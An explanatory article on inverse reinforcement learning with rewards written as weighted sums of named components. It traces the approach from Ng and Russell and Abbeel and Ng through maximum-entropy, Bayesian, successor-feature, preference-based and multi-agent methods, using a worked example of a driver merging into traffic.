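# Inferring an agent's goals as a weighted mixture of named reward components

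## What does it mean to write a reward as a weighted mixture of named components?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use an agent's recorded behaviour to infer the reward it seems to pursue. It reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer writes down a numerical reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The agent whose behaviour is recorded is called the demonstrator, and can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program.

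A reward could in principle be any function, so researchers have to narrow the search. One long-standing way is to assume that the reward is the sum of a few named quantities, such as progress, collision risk or another person's welfare, each multiplied by a weight. The researcher chooses the quantities and estimates the weights from the agent's behaviour.

### The parts of the problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, which for a driver might include the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The agent picks an action, such as changing lane, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes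 later rewards count less. The value of a policy is the average total discounted reward the agent collects by following it.

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning goes from a policy, or in practice from some recorded sequences of states and actions (trajectories), to a reward that would account for them. Under the assumption of named quantities, that reward has the form

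R(s, a) = w1 f1(s, a) + w2 f2(s, a) + ... + wk fk(s, a)

where s is the state and a the action. Each f is a component, a measurable term such as distance covered or closeness to the next car. Each w is a weight, the number that fixes how much the component counts. Many papers call the components features or objectives. The components are known from the start, and only the k weights are unknown.

### Where the weighted sum came from

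Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) begin the history of inferring an agent's objective in 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of recovering the objective behind a given controller and solved it for systems with a single input. Stuart Russell put the problem in terms of reinforcement learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) worked it out for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One can list a reward for each state when there are few states, but not when there are infinitely many, so for the infinite case they approximated the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and searched for the weights.

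Ng and Russell also ran into a problem the field still faces. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and many less trivial rewards fit equally well. To break ties, they preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They also added a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

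The fixed functions in that scheme needed no everyday meaning. Everyday names became prominent with *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), whose main example was highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng admitted that, although they could both drive, they could not confidently write down the weights. In a footnote, they remarked that the "true" reward of driving is perhaps personal happiness, which is easy to state in English but does not help an algorithm.

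Their paper also contains the small piece of algebra that makes the linear form so convenient. The value of a policy is the average of its discounted rewards. Put the weighted sum in place of the reward, and the weights, being constants, move outside the average:

value of policy = w1 μ1 + w2 μ2 + ... + wk μk

Here μ1 is the average discounted total of the first component under that policy, μ2 that of the second, and so on. Abbeel and Ng called these averages feature expectations. Two policies with the same k averages earn the same reward whatever the weights are, even if they drive quite differently. For inference, a long record of driving can therefore be reduced to k numbers.

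The linear form is still in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces inverse reinforcement learning by assuming that the true reward is linear in its features. Shi and Knox (2026) also adopt the linear form in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They credit Ng and Russell with the argument that linear rewards are computationally necessary and generally sufficient, because any nonlinearity can be built into the components themselves. They add that people can interpret the resulting reward.

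Assuming that a reward is a weighted sum of components rules out almost nothing by itself. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that with one component for every pair of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward. The assumption restricts the possible rewards only when the list of components is short, but a short list is what makes the approach attractive. They also showed that if the true reward differs from the weighted sum by a small error in each state, the guarantee on the learned policy's performance weakens in proportion to the largest such error. If the list omits something the demonstrator cares about a great deal, the error can be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

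A more basic reason to infer the reward, rather than copy the behaviour, is that a reward carries over to situations the demonstrator never met. Traffic is different every time, so replaying a recorded drive would be dangerous. Arora and Doshi (2018) likewise argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward remains a useful starting point for a second agent, even if that agent's task differs slightly from the first's.

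### A driver joining traffic

In an invented example, a driver on a slip road has three options, and an observer has watched ten merges.

| Option | Progress | Risk | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Merge gently | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 |

Suppose the reward is wp × progress − ws × risk. The minus sign means that a positive ws represents a dislike of risk. With both weights at 1, going now earns 0.4, merging gently 0.5 and waiting 0.3, so merging gently is best. Doubling wp to 2 changes the rewards to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7, so going now becomes best. When both weights are positive, the ranking depends only on the ratio wp/ws. The driver should go now if the ratio is above 4/3, wait if it is below 1/3, and merge gently if it is in between.

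If the driver always chose the best option, no ratio of weights fits the record. Over the ten merges, the driver averaged 0.70 progress and 0.26 risk. Always merging gently would have given the same progress at 0.20 risk, so a driver who minded risk even slightly could not have produced this record. A driver who cared only about progress would have gone all ten times. A mix of all three options is optimal only if they tie, and they tie only when both weights are zero, which is Ng and Russell's useless answer again.

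The usual solution is to assume that the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes. In a Boltzmann choice model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(reward). With both weights at 1, the driver goes now 33% of the time, merges gently 37% and waits 30%, which is close to picking at random. With both weights at 10, the figures are 24%, 67% and 9%. The ratio of the weights and the ranking of the options are unchanged, but the driver is much more consistent. Under this model, the overall size of the weights therefore indicates how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. When actions have later consequences, the same formula applies to the long-run value of each action. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses it that way and multiplies the values by a separate number that sets the consistency. Recovering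 the weights then means finding the pair that makes the ten observed choices most probable.

### Three things that go by the name of mixture

Noise is only one explanation of the two, six and two. The others involve different meanings of the word "mixture", and papers often don't specify which one they use.

The mixture described above is within a single reward. One driver always cares about both progress and risk, in fixed proportion. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "mixture" in this sense when it describes a speaker who weighs honesty against kindness in one remark.

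The record could also come from several perfectly consistent drivers, for example two in a hurry, six moderate and two nervous. This is a mixture of demonstrators, and each group that shares a set of weights is a demonstrator type. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave an early version for a single person, who may drive safely to the store one day and rush to a meeting the next. The recorded trips are unlabeled, so the algorithm has to sort them and estimate each group's weights at the same time. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, did this with simulated walkers on a grid. One type liked grass and the other liked rocks, and the algorithm received ten trajectories from each type, shuffled together.

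A population's overall behaviour is the average of its members' behaviour, which can differ greatly from the behaviour produced by averaging their weights. Suppose a hurried driver has wp = 2 and ws = 1, and a nervous one has wp = 1 and ws = 4. If both always choose their best option, the hurried driver always goes and the nervous one always waits. On a road with equal numbers of each, half the drivers go, half wait, and none merges gently. Averaging their weights gives wp = 1.5 and ws = 2.5, and a driver with those weights merges gently every time. An analyst who fits a single set of weights to a divided population can therefore end up describing a driver who isn't in it.

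In a third reading, the mixture is the rule that turns component values into one reward, called the mixing function. The weighted sum is the simplest such rule. A more flexible rule might change the weights with the circumstances. If ws rose in the rain, for example, the same driver who goes on dry days would wait on wet ones. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for household robots in which a language model turns an instruction into weights. In the paper's illustration, a robot searching a house at midnight while a child sleeps gets weights of 0 on time, 0.3 on exploration and 0.7 on safety. A robot whose user is in a hurry gets 1, 0 and 0.

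A mixing function can also combine the terms in some way other than addition. If the driver's reward is progress × (1 − risk), going now is worth 0.40, merging gently 0.56 and waiting 0.36. This ranks the options in the same order as the weighted sum with equal weights, but the two rules differ at the extremes. An option with a risk of 1 is worth nothing under the product, however much progress it brings, while under the sum enough progress can always offset the risk. Abbeel and Ng listed rewards that are non-linear in the features as an open problem in 2004. A learned mixing function can capture such rewards, but it adds more unknowns, and the weights no longer have one fixed value to report.

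(Abbeel and Ng also "mix" policies, by flipping a coin before setting off and following one policy for the whole trip. That changes how an agent behaves and leaves its reward alone.)

### When the other cars respond

So far the risk of going now has been a fixed 0.6. On a real road, it depends on whether the driver already in the lane brakes or holds speed, and that driver has a reward too. A Markov game is a setting in which several agents, each with its own reward, act in a shared, changing environment. Here the two players are the merging driver and the driver in the lane, and the positions of both cars a second later depend on what both drivers do.

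In a game, an agent's best option depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose the merging driver prefers to go if the other brakes and to wait if the other holds speed, while the driver in the lane prefers to brake if the other goes, to avoid being hit, and to hold speed if the other waits. There are then two equilibria, one where the first driver goes and the second brakes, and one where the first waits and the second holds speed, and the same two people with the same weights could settle into either.

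Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a noisy version of equilibrium, the quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent makes Boltzmann choices given how the others behave. It approaches an ordinary equilibrium as the noise falls to zero. Inference is harder in this setting because a driver's cautious wait may reflect either the driver's own weights or a correct guess about the other car. *DIML* (2026), a paper on inferring a game's rules from its players' behaviour, describes recovering agents' rewards as ill-posed without added structure, and a short list of components is one such structure.

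### Fewer unknowns, readable names

People who use a weighted sum expect two benefits. One is that having fewer unknowns makes the inference tractable. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a 128-by-128 grid, which they divided into 64 square regions with one reward component each. This left 64 weights to infer instead of a separate reward for each of the 16,384 cells. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few sample trajectories, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions needed. The test favored their method, because the true reward was constant within each region and the algorithm was given the regions in advance.

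Their theory also supports this, because the number of demonstrations that suffices for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of components and does not depend on the number of states. In practice they sometimes needed far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives. In a driving simulator with 15 components, one two-minute drive per style was enough to imitate five driving styles, although they could judge this only by eye and by comparing averages. Hwang and colleagues said their method was faster than traditional inverse reinforcement learning because it had at most five weights to find per user, but they first had to train a policy across the whole range of possible weights.

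Abbeel and Ng acknowledged a limitation to these savings. Their guarantee covers how well the learned policy performs under the demonstrator's reward, and the algorithm can meet it without finding the right weights. This hardly matters to someone who wants a robot that drives well, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know the demonstrator's goals, because their main question is whether behaviour can determine the weights.

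Named components are also meant to make the result readable. Among Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles, the weight on collisions was −0.0767 for a "nice" driver, who avoided other cars, and +0.2340 for a "nasty" driver told to hit as many as possible. The weights also separated malice from indifference in two other drivers with the same average collision score, 0.0600. One drove off-road on the right and swerved back to hit cars in the right lane, and the collision weight was the largest of the six that Abbeel and Ng printed. The other stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone, crashing into whatever was ahead. For that driver, the collision weight was the smallest in size, and most of the weight was on the middle lane.

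The same hope now leads people to use this approach to infer the goals of AI systems. Murthy and colleagues borrowed a model of polite speech from cognitive science with three named components: being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. They gave language models short scenes in which a speaker must comment on something like a friend's cake, had them choose from eight possible remarks, and inferred the weights from those choices using a Boltzmann model. When a prompt told the models to be informative or to be kind, the inferred weights moved in the expected direction, and further than they do in people given the same goals. That is decent evidence that the labels track something, at least for models of early 2025 answering multiple-choice questions.

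There are other ways to make a reward readable besides building it from named components. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRACE* that inverse reinforcement learning usually yields a black box, so they have a language model write the reward as program code that a person can inspect. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the hidden objective of a trained language model as a neural network, then searches that network for features that reward cheating. A weighted sum has the advantage of needing no separate interpretation step, since its components are named before the fitting starts.

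Someone chose each component, though, and each one stands for a particular measurement. When Shi and Knox show how to turn the aims of driving into measurable terms, "drive safely" becomes "minimize collisions", which in turn becomes peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Strictly, a weight fitted to that component applies to peak acceleration or jerk rather than safety itself. Abbeel and Ng wrote that their weights "generally make intuitive sense", but said in the same sentence that their theory guaranteed nothing about them.

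## How are the weights recovered from behaviour?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly estimates the demonstrator's weights, but it can succeed without finding the correct ones because it only needs a policy whose total for each reward component matches the demonstrator's. Later methods also assume something about how demonstrators make mistakes, which lets them use the estimated weights themselves as their result.

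### Matching component totals

Matching the demonstrator's averages is enough because the value of a policy is w·μ = w1 μ1 + ... + wk μk. If the demonstrator's averages are μE and the learner's are μ, the gap in value between them is w·(μE − μ). If μ is within a distance ε of μE and the weight vector w has length at most 1, the gap is at most ε. This holds for every such w, including the demonstrator's, whatever it is.

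The argument holds only if the reward is linear. A fourth option in the merging example could be squeezing into a smaller gap, with progress 0.7 and risk 0.35. A driver who merges gently six times in ten and squeezes in the other four averages 0.70 progress and 0.26 risk, the same as the driver on record. Any weighted sum of progress and risk gives the two drivers the same average reward. If the reward is instead progress × (1 − risk), the new driver averages 0.518 and the driver on record averages 0.488. A learner could therefore match the demonstrator's average progress and risk and still do better or worse than the demonstrator.

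Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a match in rounds. It keeps a list of policies, and in each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then works out the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the widest margin falls below ε.

With the original three options, the search starts from a policy of always waiting. The recorded driver had more progress and more risk than that, so the first weights reward both, and the best policy under them is always to go. The next weights, which must favour the driver over both always waiting and always going, are 0.64 on progress and −0.77 on risk, and they make merging gently best. After that, no weights favour the driver over all three policies, so the search ends. Mixing the policies in the proportions two, six and two reproduces the driver's averages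 exactly.

In general, the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of components, k, and a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough. But, as before, only zero weights make a mix of all three options optimal, so the search ends without weights that explain the driver's record.

### From totals to weights

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that matching is also ambiguous because many different patterns of behaviour have the same component totals. If squeezing in is a fourth option, the driver's averages fix the share of gentle merges at 60%, but squeezing in could take any share of the remaining 40%, as long as going and waiting split the rest evenly.

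They chose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the component totals. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any less even choice would favour some trajectories without support from the component totals. In the four-option example, the maximum-entropy answer keeps gentle merging at 60% and gives each of the other three options 13.3%.

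The weights appear when one solves this problem in general. Write ζ for a trajectory, f(ζ) for its component totals and f̃ for the average totals in the demonstrations. The task is to maximize the entropy of P subject to two conditions, that the probabilities sum to 1 and that the average of f(ζ) under P equals f̃. The standard technique attaches a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each condition. Setting the derivative for each trajectory to zero makes log P(ζ) equal to w·f(ζ) plus a constant, so

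P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ′)) over all trajectories ζ′.

The multipliers on the matching conditions are the reward weights. The Boltzmann formula, used earlier to model mistakes, therefore also follows from matching the totals and assuming nothing more.

One then finds the weights by maximizing the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

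L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) with respect to a weight is the average total of that component that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂w = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

or observed totals minus expected totals. If the demonstrator collects more of a component than the model predicts, its weight should go up. If the demonstrator collects less, it should go down. At the maximum the difference is zero, so the fitted model matches the totals and inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

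The problem is also easy to climb. The first term of L is linear in w. The second derivatives of log Z(w) are the variances and covariances of the component totals under the model, so log Z(w) can only curve upwards and L can only curve downwards. L is therefore concave, and a method that keeps stepping uphill cannot get stuck on a false peak. (The peak may still be flat, in which case several sets of weights fit equally well.)

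All of this holds when actions have predictable results. When they don't, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on the demonstrator's behaviour. They mention a more exact procedure that makes better use of limited data, but its likelihood is no longer concave.

### Fitting the driver

With wp = ws = 1, the three options have the probabilities given earlier (0.332, 0.367 and 0.301), so the average progress is 0.709 and the average risk is 0.303.

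| | Observed | Expected at wp = ws = 1 | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.70 | 0.709 | wp falls very slightly |
| Risk | 0.26 | 0.303 | ws rises |

The driver took less risk than the model predicts, so the safety weight ws must rise. Predicted progress is slightly too high, so the first step lowers the progress weight wp a little. But as ws grows, the model predicts that the driver will go less often, and predicted average progress drops below the driver's 0.70, which then pushes wp up too.

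Here one can skip the climbing, because two weights are just enough to reproduce three probabilities. The driver merged gently three times as often as either alternative, so its reward must exceed each of theirs by log 3, about 1.10:

- against going now: −0.3 wp + 0.4 ws = 1.10
- against waiting: 0.3 wp − 0.1 ws = 1.10

Adding the two equations gives ws = 7.32, and then wp = 6.10. The safety weight is 1.2 times the progress weight, so this driver would give up 1.2 units of progress to avoid one unit of risk. The second guess in Abbeel and Ng's search had the same ratio, but only because the driver happened to go and wait equally often.

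Scaling both weights up or down changes only how consistent the driver is. Doubling them would make the driver merge gently 82% of the time instead of 60%, and halving them would reduce this to 46%. A driver who merged gently all ten times would have no finite best fit, because larger weights would always make that record slightly more probable.

Averages from a few demonstrations are also uncertain, and matching them exactly treats them as more precise than they are. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that allowing for this uncertainty amounts to subtracting a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. The penalty keeps the weights finite and tends to push unimportant ones to zero. It would help with the ten merges, because the fitted weights make that record only about three times as probable as wp = ws = 1 does.

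### The cost of the normalising sum

Z(w) is easy to compute when there are three options. If the driver chose among three actions every second for twenty seconds, Z(w) would have about 3.5 billion terms, and its value changes whenever the weights do.

Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing the trajectories by working backwards from the end, computing for each state the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from it. An action's probability is the share of that sum from continuations that start with that action. A forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate how often the agent visits each state, and multiplying the visits by the components gives the expected totals. Each gradient step repeats both passes and takes work proportional to the number of states times actions times time steps. Shah and colleagues arrive at the same scaling for their 2026 method, which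 means that doubling the side of a square grid quadruples the work.

This took little enough computation to use on a city's road network. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments with 900,000 possible transitions between them, and described routes by 22 components, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They had GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers. To save time, they compared each recorded route with a smaller set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

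Given only the start and the destination, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%, and a rival method based on margins matched 75.3%. The gains are modest but statistically significant. Fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour also allowed the weights to be expressed in seconds. Each extra road segment on a route, for instance, counted as 1.4 seconds in addition to its length.

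Ziebart and colleagues apply their Boltzmann formula to whole routes. An alternative applies it to one action at a time, using each action's long-run value, and can give different probabilities. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the route version gives each route a probability of one third. In the action version, the driver first picks between two equally good roads, so the route that doesn't share its first road gets a half and the others get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because a route's probability then depends on where the roads fork, and the best policy may not be the most probable one. The action version scored 77.3% on the taxi data, so the difference was small in practice. For a single decision like the merge, the two versions are identical.

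### A distribution over weights

The methods so far produce one best-fitting set of weights, without showing how many others would fit almost as well. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions to obtain a probability distribution over rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights after seeing the behaviour (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the behaviour under those weights.

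Suppose only three pairs of weights are possible for the merging driver and all are equally likely at the start.

| wp, ws | After 10 merges | After 100 merges in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 6.10, 7.32 | 53% | 99.7% |
| 10, 10 | 30% | 0.3% |

The prior can strongly affect the result when data are scarce. If the three candidates are replaced by a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the most probable weights after ten merges are about 0.1 and 0.3. A driver with those weights would choose almost at random, because the prior makes the large weights needed for consistent choices improbable. Many papers therefore represent consistency with the separate multiplier mentioned earlier, usually written β. The choices depend only on β times the weights, so with β = 5 the same exact fit has weights of 1.22 and 1.46, which are plausible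 under this prior.

Outside toy examples, nobody can list every candidate set of weights, so the usual approach is to sample from the posterior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a standard sampler, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It adds a little random noise to the current weights, then compares the old and new weights by how well they explain the data and how probable they are under the prior. It always accepts the new weights if they score better and sometimes accepts them if they score worse. To judge each proposal, it must solve the planning problem again, here with 100 rounds of value updates. On a grid of 100 cells with 16 components and 20 trajectories, 500 sweeps took 134 seconds.

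The paper's sampler separated two types of demonstrator perfectly, but its weights look much less reliable. The paper reports an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered weights after scaling both to length 1. Two vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart, so by this measure the recovered direction had almost nothing to do with the true one, though the paper describes the relevant weights as accurately recovered. The sampler's steps may have been too small. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so even 500 accepted steps would typically move a weight by only about 0.2, while the prior spreads the weights over a range several times wider.

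Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by starting from the other end. Getting from rewards to long-run values takes a full planning calculation, but getting from values to rewards takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the best action in the next state)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and γ is the discount factor. The researchers therefore put the distribution on the values, check it against the demonstrator's choices, and calculate the rewards from the values. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), used this idea with a sampler. The newer version is faster because it uses a neural network to fit a bell-shaped approximation.

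They tested it on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. If a method's uncertainty is right, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Theirs did so for 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for the slower sampler and 52.1% for an earlier fast method. Policies based on the new method's average reward scored 70.8, compared with 75.4 for the sampler's, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

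These are good results, but the simulated demonstrators followed the same Boltzmann model that the inference assumes, and real people may not. The results show that reliable error bars can be computed with a manageable amount of computation. However, the method infers a reward for each state and action, so anyone who wants a few named weights would still have to add the components.

### Computing values once per component

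A weighted sum offers its own way to avoid repeated planning. The long-run value of an action splits up just as the reward does:

Q(s, a) = w1 ψ1(s, a) + ... + wk ψk(s, a)

In this formula, ψ1(s, a) is the discounted total of the first component that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy. Researchers call ψ1 to ψk successor features. After computing them once, researchers can calculate the value of any action under new weights with k multiplications and a sum.

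Successor features depend on a fixed policy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so they may not fit a driver with different weights. Suppose the 0.6 risk of going now also covers the minute of driving after the merge. A driver who cares more about safety would leave more room during that minute, and the true figure might be 0.4. Recombining the old numbers gives the correct value of the old way of driving under the new weights, but does not identify the best way to drive under them.

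*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) handles this by starting from old successor features and then correcting them. Its system, BASIS, first learns many tasks in one environment by ordinary reinforcement learning. From these it learns a set of components shared by all the tasks, the successor features for those components, and separate weights for each task. For a new demonstrator, BASIS starts from the average of the old weights, then adjusts the weights and the successor features until they explain the demonstrator's actions. A penalty keeps the successor features consistent with the components.

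In one test, BASIS was first trained to pick one kind of fruit at a time, then given demonstrations from an agent that wanted 80% red fruit and 20% orange. It predicted rewards better after 100 demonstrations than the other methods did after 1,000. On a simulated highway where the demonstrator preferred the left lane, the BASIS policy stayed in that lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative. But even with 10,000 fruit-picking demonstrations, the learned policy scored 15 points below the expert's 40.

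BASIS also needs training on tasks relevant to the demonstrator's, as the paper acknowledges. Its weights are quick to find, but a bigger drawback for anyone who wants to read them is that they apply to components learned by a neural network, which have no names.

Two papers from 2024 develop the idea further. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* combines successor features with a posterior over the reward's parameters. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* returns to Abbeel and Ng's problem. If the reward is a weighted sum and the weight vector has a maximum length, the learner's worst possible shortfall is proportional to the distance between its component totals and the demonstrator's. Training can therefore reduce that distance directly, without searching for the weights.

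### Learning from comparisons

A person can also reveal weights by judging other people's behaviour, or a robot's. Shown two trajectories, the person makes a Boltzmann choice between them, known in this setting as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first preferred) = exp(w·f(first)) / [exp(w·f(first)) + exp(w·f(second))]

The normalising sum now has only two terms, so fitting the weights requires no planning. Someone with the merging driver's fitted weights, asked to choose between going now and merging gently, would pick the gentle merge 75% of the time.

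Hwang and colleagues tried inferring a household robot's weights from demonstrations, comparisons and written instructions. The robot's five named objectives were time efficiency, path efficiency, exploring the house, looking at objects, and safety. The weights could not be negative and had to sum to 1. Because the robot's policy could already act on any such weights, the researchers could fit a demonstration by adjusting only the five weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For comparisons, they showed people either two single trajectories or two groups of trajectories, with each group generated from one set of weights. For instructions, they asked ChatGPT for the weights.

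They tested five scenarios, each of which called for one or two objectives, and compared the inferred weights with weights chosen by human experts. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They also showed people pairs of trajectories made for different scenarios and measured the win rate, which is how often people picked the one made for a given scenario. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

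| Source of the weights | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| 1 instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.614 | 0.600 |

When all five weights must be non-negative, setting each to 0.2 gives a similarity score of at least 0.45 against any target, and 0.63 against a target split evenly between two objectives. Fifty single comparisons therefore did worse than weighting all five objectives equally, and it took 500 to reach 0.897. One demonstration did somewhat better than equal weighting. Only the group comparisons were clearly informative from little feedback, probably because the effect of a set of weights is easier to see in two trajectories than in one. Even their win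 rate was just 0.65. People preferred the results from the written instruction to those from the demonstration, even though the instruction produced weights further from the experts', so matching the experts' weights more closely doesn't necessarily satisfy users better.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) takes the weights as given and learns the components, the reverse of the problem Hwang and colleagues worked on. A teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and marks which stretch is better under those weights, or that neither is. The method learns a separate reward for each objective from many such judgements made under different weights. It then trains one policy that can follow any weights. In tests that included energy management and highway driving, this policy matched or beat one trained on the true rewards. The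 true rewards define success, so where the policy did better, it was presumably because the learned rewards were easier to train on. The teacher's task is difficult, since it involves judging which behaviour is better when, say, safety has a weight of 0.7 and speed has a weight of 0.3.

According to Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Cherukuri and Lala's *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that a person comparing two trajectories privately applies some unknown weighting before answering. Drago and colleagues drop that assumption. They let the person prefer either trajectory, call the two equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better at something.

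The distinction between equal and incomparable matters for the merging driver. Going now beats waiting by 0.6 on progress and loses by 0.5 on risk. With equal weights, these differences nearly cancel, so the Bradley-Terry model gives close to even odds, as it would for two identical trajectories. Drago and colleagues' model distinguishes these cases. The score for preferring one trajectory depends on the sum of the differences, the score for "equal" is constant, and the score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of the differences. As in a Boltzmann choice, higher scores make an answer exponentially more likely.

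Allowing people to call two trajectories incomparable makes the fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can keep the convexity of the maximum-entropy problem. If someone calls two trajectories incomparable, the first may be much faster and the second much safer, or the other way round. Both explanations fit equally well, but the midpoint between them, where the trajectories are equally fast and equally safe, fits badly. The likelihood therefore has two peaks with a dip in between, and a method that only moves towards higher likelihood can stop at the wrong peak. Their error bound therefore includes a term that does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

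## What changes when several agents respond to one another?

The methods described so far treat other cars as part of the environment, so they assume that a change in the demonstrator's weights doesn't affect how those cars behave. In a Markov game, a change in one driver's weights also changes the other drivers' behaviour. If the driver on the slip road becomes more cautious, the driver in the lane becomes bolder, which gives the first driver more reason for caution. An inverse game is the problem of recovering every agent's reward from behaviour at or near an equilibrium.

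### Two cars, two weights

In an invented example, two cars meet where their lanes join, and each driver chooses how hard to push forward. Call driver 1's choice u1 and driver 2's u2. Researchers in this area usually write costs to be minimized instead of rewards to be maximized, so let

cost to driver i = (ui − 1)² + wi ui uj

where j is the other driver. The first component is the cost of departing from a preferred push of 1. The second is conflict, which is large when both drivers push hard, and wi is how much driver i minds it. (A driver could mind conflict out of fear for the car or out of concern for the other person, which this component can't distinguish.)

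Setting the derivative to zero gives each driver's best reply to the other:

ui = 1 − wi uj / 2

At an equilibrium, each driver's push is the best reply to the other's. If both weights are 1, each driver pushes at 0.667. If w1 drops to 0.8, driver 1 pushes harder, at 0.75, and driver 2 eases off to 0.625, even though driver 2's weight hasn't changed. Inverse games are circular because the behaviour the model predicts for one agent depends on everyone's weights. An algorithm that improves its guesses of the weights step by step therefore has to find a new equilibrium for every guess. Here that means solving two linear equations, but in real traffic it means repeatedly planning for every driver until the plans are consistent with one another.

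Going backwards can be much easier. Suppose an observer sees pushes of 0.8 and 0.5. Rearranging the best reply gives wi = 2(1 − ui)/uj, so

- w1 = 2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.8
- w2 = 2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 1.25

The observer can read off each weight separately, using only that driver's move and the partner's, because the record already contains the equilibrium.

The shortcut only postpones solving the game, because the point of inferring a reward was to predict behaviour in new situations, and those predictions require solving it. Suppose driver 1 meets a new partner with w2 = 0, who doesn't mind conflict at all and pushes at 1. Driver 1's best reply is now 0.6, but anyone who left the old partner's 0.5 in the formula would predict 0.8.

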